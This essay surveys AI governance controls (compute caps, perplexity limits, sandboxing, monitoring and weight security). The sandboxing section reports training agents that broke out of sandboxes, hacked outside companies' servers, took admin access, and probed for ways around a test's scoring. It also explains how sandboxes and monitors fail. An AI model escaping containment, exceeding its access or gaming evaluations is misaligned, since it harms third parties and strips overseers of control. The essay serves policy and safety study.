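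A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that considers further AI development likely to end in human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button* (June 2025) also proposes using control over compute to halt AI development.

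*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two forms of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a developer may use in a given period, such as 10²¹ a month. A government could enforce it by rationing time on shared computers, or by requiring chips that count their own operations and stop at the limit. A hardware cap limits the chips a developer may own. A ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, for example, would allow a company 5 H100s or 16 A100s. Enforcing this cap would require a register of chips and a way to confirm where each one is.

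### How inspectors would check a cap

Countries would have little reason to obey a cap if they suspected their rivals of ignoring it, so the MIRI draft is largely about verification. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out the scheme, in which each government moves every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Hardware there checks that nobody is using the chips for a prohibited run, ideally by distinguishing training from inference without revealing much else about the owner's work. Officials track new chips from the factory so that only monitored data centres receive them. Other countries then verify these steps for themselves.

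The draft agreement lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside the monitored centres. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. At that rate, a secret run on one cluster would take five years to reach the cap, which looks safe enough, but fifty clusters working together could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about ten times the cap.

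Training a model across scattered clusters is currently difficult because the chips must exchange so much data, but researchers are trying to make it easier. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem than new ones. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few suppliers, so officials would know where to look for new chips. But chips already smuggled may have left no records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. If inspectors can't trust the monitoring equipment, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it. That would also end the permitted uses, so it is a last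 resort.

### What compute offers people who distrust forecasts

Someone who accepts the unpredictability argument can still support a compute limit, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, and has to set aside many chips. In a 2025 interview with Transformer, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. A developer would not start a run of that size by accident, and it would be hard to conceal.

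Loss also falls smoothly as training compute increases, so a cap should stop models from getting much better at prediction in general. But loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that illustrate this. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully by writing out intermediate steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it had not been obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels.

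Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further and said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the graph. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that although models improved at mathematics as their loss fell, nearly everything about them was improving over the same period, so the graph alone can't show how much one caused the other.

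A compute cap therefore can't guarantee that a model will lack a particular skill. It assumes that models trained with less compute will have fewer dangerous abilities overall, including ones nobody has thought to test for. That assumption is reasonable for two models built with the same methods, but much less reasonable if one is built several years later.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better network designs, better training procedures and better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ now will take

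$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. Barnett cites estimates of $r$ from 3 to 60. The range is enormous, probably in part because there is no agreed way to decide when two models have the same capability. For a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, it gives:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
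| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

At the slow rate, developers can train a model with the capability under a 10²⁴ cap after a little over two years. At the fast rate, this takes about seven months, and within a year a single unmonitored cluster would be enough to train one.

The last figure in the table is hard to believe. It roughly equals the compute that Google's researchers used for all the experiments in their 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they ran those experiments on one machine with eight chips. A 60-fold gain may well be a fair measurement of some period or task, but it probably can't continue for three years.

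Even so, large gains happen quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute, which put it well below the threshold.

A cap might also slow down these improvements, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Barnett tested this in the 2025 study by collecting 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some ideas need many chips but little running time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but used hardware capable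 of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are very tight, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and eight H100s fit in a single ordinary server. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically.

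The study has gaps, most of which Barnett acknowledges. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often later checks that an idea holds up in large models, so the real totals were higher. He also had no access to the private methods of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and he left out reinforcement learning. But researchers with little compute would presumably waste less of it, which would make a cap even less effective than he estimates.

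Compute requirements for research are also growing. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. But a quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, and a FLOP cap would not stop ideas like those. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research that makes AI generally more capable or makes distributed training easier. Such a rule is far more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett mentions tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

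### Capability from outside the training run

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token, so the 100-billion-parameter model in the first example would use about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, or about one 45-millionth of its training compute. A user can therefore devote a lot of computation to a difficult problem and stay far below the thresholds in the law. Barnett raises the possibility that dangerous results will require very large amounts of inference. In that case, only big clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters under the draft agreement.

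Training after pretraining causes a similar problem. A limit on pretraining compute alone would miss the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the EU and California sensibly count towards their thresholds. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that, in OpenAI's figures, the loss of its models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

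Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate answers written by a stronger one, takes even less compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 800,000 examples. The model scored 55.5% on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training ignores the compute used to train the stronger model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million, and DeepSeek's small models almost certainly cost far less.

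Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers who set a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She thus uses the unpredictability argument against compute limits themselves. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later, although Falcon used about five times as much compute by the formula above. If a law has to have a threshold, Hooker prefers one that changes as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

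Heim and Koessler had defended thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while accepting much of this criticism. They call compute a crude proxy for risk and say that it shouldn't determine which precautions a developer has to take. They recommend it as a first screen to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it easily, know it before training and check it from outside. The alternatives are worse for this purpose, since a regulator can't, for example, use test results to decide which models to test.

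This is a good defence of the EU and Californian laws, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork or a model that escapes scrutiny for a while. It is a much weaker defence of a cap, because no closer review follows and a dangerous model just under the limit is therefore legal.

### Limits based on perplexity

A compute cap weakens because it restricts what goes into training while researchers improve what comes out. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting something closer to the output. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. If a model gives probability $q_i$ to the correct token at each of $n$ places in a text, then

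$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i .$$

This is the same quantity as loss, and OpenAI measures it on text that the model hasn't seen in training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text is a fixed sample of the company's own code. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 means about 40%.

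These differences look small compared with the changes in ability that came with them. Pachocki says that when OpenAI moved to a model with a score of about 0.76, or 47%, it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. According to the Free Press Journal, he said that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them. OpenAI's chief scientist is therefore conceding the main empirical premise of the unpredictability argument and using it as a reason to stop at a line agreed in advance.

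He wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Developers would not exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the software that now checks models by reading their written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the proposal.

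Comparing models from different companies would take some work, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 800 tokens and has 1.0. Both total 800 for the file, so they predict it equally well, but the first appears to be better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this. Microsoft avoided the problem by using the same tokens and test set as OpenAI, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it considers close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

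The choice of test text also matters. A limit based on code would not restrict a model that predicts OpenAI's code poorly but viral proteins very well. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version, in which developers agree for at least a few months not to train any model with a lower perplexity than today's best. One objection in the paper is that a company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not catch a subtler one,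 and it can be unclear whether an unusual training method is meant to evade the limit.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens while the limit is in force. Companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities might quickly rise to near where they would have been without it. Thieves could also take the unused methods to a company that had never agreed to the limit. And existing pretrained models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way to build stronger systems without breaking the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would buy time and other restrictions could follow. They would prefer one that also limits research on pretraining methods, as MIRI's draft does.

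A perplexity limit only partly fits the definition of a capability-independent safeguard. As with a compute cap, developers can agree on the number before training and stop any run that reaches it, without testing whether the model can hack. Unlike a compute cap, it also stays equally strict as pretraining methods improve. But perplexity is measured on the model itself and is a rough gauge of its general ability. If the "other measurements" include tests of hacking or biology, that part of the limit would be an ordinary capability-triggered safeguard.

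### Amodei's proposals

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to go slowly enough to be safe. He outlines five principles for American legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators with access like that of employees, a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, and safety standards that depend on capability. None of the five limits compute, judging by the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

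Amodei's fifth principle would let the authorities stop the training or use of models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press, published by WPXI). This safeguard is triggered by capability, so applying it to training requires either testing the model partway through or relying on a forecast of its capabilities.

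The waiting period is closer to a control that developers can fix in advance. After training a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will start with only 14 days. Someone would have to judge whether a model is "much more capable" but would not need to know in what way. The rule could also keep a compute limit effective for longer, because it would slow the use of AI to find more efficient training methods.

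Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would also require measuring what the system can do.

### Setting the level

Legislators can decide to limit training compute without knowing what a particular model will do. They also don't need a list of hazards, which makes a compute limit easier to choose than a data filter.

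One way to choose the cap is to look at existing models. If people have used models trained with a certain amount of compute for years without disaster, a cap at or below that amount seems fairly safe, and nobody has to predict any single network's abilities. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP looks very cautious by this standard because it is far below GPT-4's compute, but it becomes looser as training methods improve. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. If methods have since become just three times as efficient each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP did in 2022, which is about four times GPT-4's compute. If progress has been faster, the cap permits a good deal more.

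A cap that is meant to stay equally strict therefore has to fall every year, and somebody has to forecast the progress of AI research to decide how fast. This isn't obviously easier than making a forecast about one network, since current estimates of that progress range from 3 to 60. Larsen and colleagues' version of Pachocki's proposal avoids this difficulty for pretraining by fixing perplexity at today's level, but reinforcement learning can still make models with that perplexity more dangerous.

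A cap's effectiveness depends on what the permitted models can do. A model below the limit that is good at AI research could find efficiency gains that make the limit useless, and Barnett expects controls on human researchers to be far less effective once models can do this. Pachocki says AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

A cap also does nothing to contain a dangerous model once someone has trained it. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government that deletes its copy cannot prove to anyone else that no other copy exists.

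## Limits on what the model can reach during training and use

A developer who has trained a dangerous model can still decide what to connect it to. A language model only produces text, so it can send an email, delete a file or attack a server only if somebody has linked it to software that turns its text into actions. In AI safety, the tools, permissions, network connections and other resources through which a model can affect the world are usually called its affordances.

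### Ability and means

To do harm, a model needs both an ability and a means of acting. Even a model that is very good at hacking can't break into a hospital's computers from a machine with no outside connection. A model with full access to the hospital's network but no hacking skill is also less dangerous, though it could still delete patient records by mistake. Data filters and compute limits reduce a model's ability, while limits on reach remove its means of acting. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI similarly considers both a model's capabilities and its access when judging its protections.

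Limiting what a model can reach should appeal to anyone who distrusts forecasts of its abilities. Nobody has a full list of those abilities, but the developer installs the model's connections and can, at least in principle, list them all. In a talk reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan argues that making models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas limiting their reach is an engineering problem that people know how to solve. The events of 2026 suggest that the engineering is harder than he implies.

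### The kinds of limit

A model working on a task such as repairing a program usually acts through a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the result, and the model reads that result before writing its next command. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer, so one physical machine can hold many virtual ones.

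The strictest limit is an air gap, where no cable or radio link connects the machine to the outside world. Most sandboxes are weaker because the computer running them has a network connection and relies on software to block the model from using it. Vaughan points out that OpenAI's isolation in July 2026 relied on a software setting rather than physical disconnection.

Many tasks need some connection, for example to a server that supplies software packages. The developer can then write a short list of permitted connections and block everything else. Each entry on the list is a place where a mistake might let the model out. Suppose there are $n$ permitted connections and each has a probability $q$ of containing a flaw that the model can find and use. If the flaws are independent (only roughly true), the chance that the model has at least one way out is

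$$P = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ were 2%, an invented figure, five connections would give a 10% chance and fifty would give 64%. So removing connections is worthwhile even for a developer who knows nothing about the model.

Least privilege applies the same thinking to permissions by giving each program or person only the access the job requires. For example, a model repairing software can edit the files in one folder and run the tests, but can't read stored passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends narrow, short-lived credentials (the digital keys that give access to a system) and strict limits on outgoing connections, so that an intruder who takes over one component doesn't gain access to the rest.

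In reinforcement learning, a developer runs many copies of a model at once, each working as an agent on its own task. Isolation between tasks gives each agent its own sandbox, with no shared place to leave files. A single shared folder can undo this isolation. If a thousand agents can all write to it, any of the 499,500 possible pairs can exchange messages. For tasks that need teamwork, the developer can provide a messaging tool that connects only the agents assigned to the same task.

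For tasks that involve the web, a developer can save copies of web pages and let the model search and read those. Nothing the model does to a saved page changes the real website. Developers can also use this approach after release. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes an option for organisations with strict rules on data, in which ChatGPT searches OpenAI's stored web content instead of the live web.

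### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was already using many of these limits when they failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several research models with reinforcement learning in May and June 2026 and did not plan to release them. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents gained both. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

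OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. They include 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions outside the sandbox and shared what they found.

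From 9 July, agents took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. They then ran their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were hacked but doesn't name them.

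Much of this effort didn't even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the right answer but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

The unsolved tasks seem to have made the agents especially likely to try to get around the barriers. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A developer can reduce this risk by removing impossible tasks or by rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't finish. OpenAI now gives such rewards more often.

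Training may also have made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak settings more often as training went on, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. This is a good reason to have the barrier in place before training starts. A gap in the sandbox lets a model out during a test, but during reinforcement learning the model can also learn to look for gaps, because an agent that cheats successfully gets the reward.

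OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but the company is describing its own failure. Outsiders have examined parts of it. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal systems, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

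### Fewer connections, and a second breach

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the other jobs one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

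The August rules required stronger sandboxes for any code a model had written. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. It also arranged its networks so that breaking into one component would not by itself give an intruder access to the internet. Business Standard reports that the company reduced the connections through which a model might get out, but kept some for collecting metrics, keeping logs and checking identities.

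By September, OpenAI was training its frontier models in an offline environment instead of giving them live internet access. On 20 September a research model got out of that environment and contacted another company's chatbot, which OpenAI blamed on a configuration mistake. OpenAI's monitoring software caught the breach, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause, the second in three months, lasted 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

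While training was paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September). The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox to reach the internet, but AISI had given its agents permission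 to use it. Even a perfectly secure sandbox would not have helped AISI, because its mistake was in deciding what to allow.

### Training without the live internet

On 23 October, OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models have no live internet access during training. The company will keep this rule until its other safeguards are good enough to justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what would be good enough.

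The offline environment contains browsers, tools for operating a computer, places to write and run code, and a very large, searchable collection of saved web pages. Agents can communicate with one another only if OpenAI has authorised it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that the models also practise in simulated online environments. Many of OpenAI's recent models power agents that browse the web and use apps for customers, so the models must learn these skills during training.

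TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing processes need outside network connections. The company also says only that "most" evaluation can be done without the live internet. "No internet access" therefore refers to what the model is allowed to use, while the computers around it keep some outside connections.

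OpenAI requires the environment's boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company. OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in the isolation, and the company used those findings to strengthen it. According to a company post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has set aside compute to keep attacking its own barriers and now considers the results when it decides whether training can go ahead.

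Anthropic has also limited its newest models' access to the open internet, starting two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom. TechCentral.ie describes the change as switching off live web access for internal evaluations. The company had its own reasons for the change, as Computertrends reports that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet three times during testing and got into the real systems of three organisations. Governments have started to respond too. According to IANS, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, and the Australian government has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

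### Four layers

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, including staying within the limits of its task. Blocking safeguards stop particular actions, and monitoring means watching for bad behaviour so that people or software can step in. OpenAI says the July incident showed it couldn't "rely on sandboxing alone".

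The July evidence supports this. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised the surrounding infrastructure when attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions instead of the bare test setup. That software includes some controls, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the model's behaviour, but the result suggests that a barrier lasts longer if the model tries to break through it less often. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that system wasn't running on those tests.

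Monitoring is useful only if somebody can stop the model quickly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work in the training environment now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also built a central switch called Control Room. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), it stops further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and blocks all requests if the switch breaks down.

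After training, OpenAI's employees can give a model used internally access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure, so the company depends more on alignment, blocking and monitoring. The model needs this wider access to do useful work. A travel-booking agent has to reach the airline's website, and a programming assistant has to be able to change code. A developer can still keep permissions narrow, but banning connections is really only practical during training and testing.

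### What isolation costs

OpenAI says its August measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, though this varies a good deal between jobs. In an essay of 30 November, the company said the September pause hurt its competitive position, since it didn't know whether other developers were following similar standards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't lose out.

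An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that almost every post he made drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't just disconnect its models. He explained that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of their changes could accidentally open a gap in the sandbox. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his view that sandboxing is more complicated than it sounds but still tractable.

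Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to full physical separation. He told Fortune that if AI data centres were cut off from the internet, research teams would in effect have to work inside them, in places such as Iowa. He doubts that the gain in safety would justify the burden for one company acting alone.

Other experts think the most dangerous tests may need an air gap anyway. Cybersecurity specialists told Alspach for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models best at hacking. These views can be reconciled, because Adler is talking about whole data centres, while a developer could air-gap only the tests of hacking ability and send a much smaller team there. His argument also depends on the company acting alone. If every developer had to do the same, staff would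 still have to move to Iowa, but no company would fall behind the others as a result.

Isolation may also make a model worse at the tasks it is later used for. OpenAI accepts that a live connection is useful for teaching browsing and other web skills. Saved pages don't change in response to events, and a simulated shop may behave differently from a real one. A model trained only offline could therefore make mistakes when it first uses live websites, where they affect other people. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training, but the policy is too new for there to be much public evidence on how well the resulting models perform.

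### How strong the barrier has to be

A developer can keep a model off the internet without forecasting its abilities. OpenAI moved towards this approach during 2026. In August, its strictest security rules still depended on capability. They applied only to Astra, its forthcoming model, and to hacking-related work, because OpenAI had found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By October, the rule against live internet access covered every frontier model in training.

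Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, is wary of anything a developer settles only at the start. Ramesh reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that Alabi faulted OpenAI for relying on a single early assessment of the model's intent. A long task can create new risks, so he wants a new check after each change on what the model can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue. This is sensible advice for an agent whose permissions change, but it applies less to a ban on connections, which doesn't depend on judging the model's intent.

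Choosing the strength of the barrier is much harder, because it has to match the model's skill at attacking it. In the example with five permitted connections, the model had a 2% chance of being able to exploit each one and a 10% chance of getting out. If a model that is better at hacking has a 10% chance of exploiting each connection, its chance of getting out is 41%, although the developer hasn't changed anything. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a model that makes a million attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

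Models also differ in how persistently they try to get past restrictions. OpenAI reported in July that when its earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. A newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A developer who had judged the sandbox by the earlier models' behaviour would have overestimated its strength.

Vaughan makes a similar point about computer security in general. Defenders have long counted on getting away with a few mistakes, because a skilled person might need weeks to find one badly configured machine. AI agents search much faster, so small errors that were once fairly safe no longer are.

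OpenAI attacks the barrier with the best existing models, which gives a useful measure of its strength. But the model in training may be better at hacking than the models that tested its sandbox. Anyone relying on the test is assuming that this gap in ability will be small, which is a forecast, though a much less detailed one than a list of the new model's abilities. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security but accepts that more powerful models may discover unknown weaknesses.

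A developer can depend less on that forecast by making the barrier much stronger than seems necessary. An air gap is the strongest such barrier, because a model can't exploit a network connection that doesn't exist. It still depends on people following the rules, since someone can plug in a cable.

Even when every connection is closed, people read what the model writes and act on it. Other software may process it too, which is why OpenAI's August rules also cover programs that a model's output could compromise. A developer can restrict who sees the output and have someone check it first, but the model is useful only if its output is used. If an engineer copies the model's code out of the sandbox and runs it on an ordinary computer, the code can reach whatever that computer can reach. The code may contain a flaw that the engineer didn't notice, and if the model is better at programming than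 the engineer, it could write a flaw that is very hard to find.

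## Protecting the weights from theft

Limits on what a model can reach apply only to copies the developer runs. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers and connect it to anything. Most of the other controls therefore depend on securing the weights, starting with the first copy the developer saves during pretraining, months before anyone tests the finished model.

### What a thief gets

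A developer who sells a model as an online service keeps the weights and sends customers only the model's answers. Because customers' requests pass through the developer's computers, the developer can read them, block dangerous ones, close accounts and, if necessary, switch the model off. These controls don't work on a stolen copy, since requests to it never reach the developer. A thief can also remove refusal training by fine-tuning, so it is little help after a theft, but data filtering still works until somebody restores the missing material.

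RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. The thief needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the fixed procedure for combining the weights with an input, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Training, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

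Theft also can't be undone, since nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral did in early 2024.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's money, skill and existing access. For each class they defined a security level, from SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop those attacks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has the protections of SL1 and SL2.

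| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
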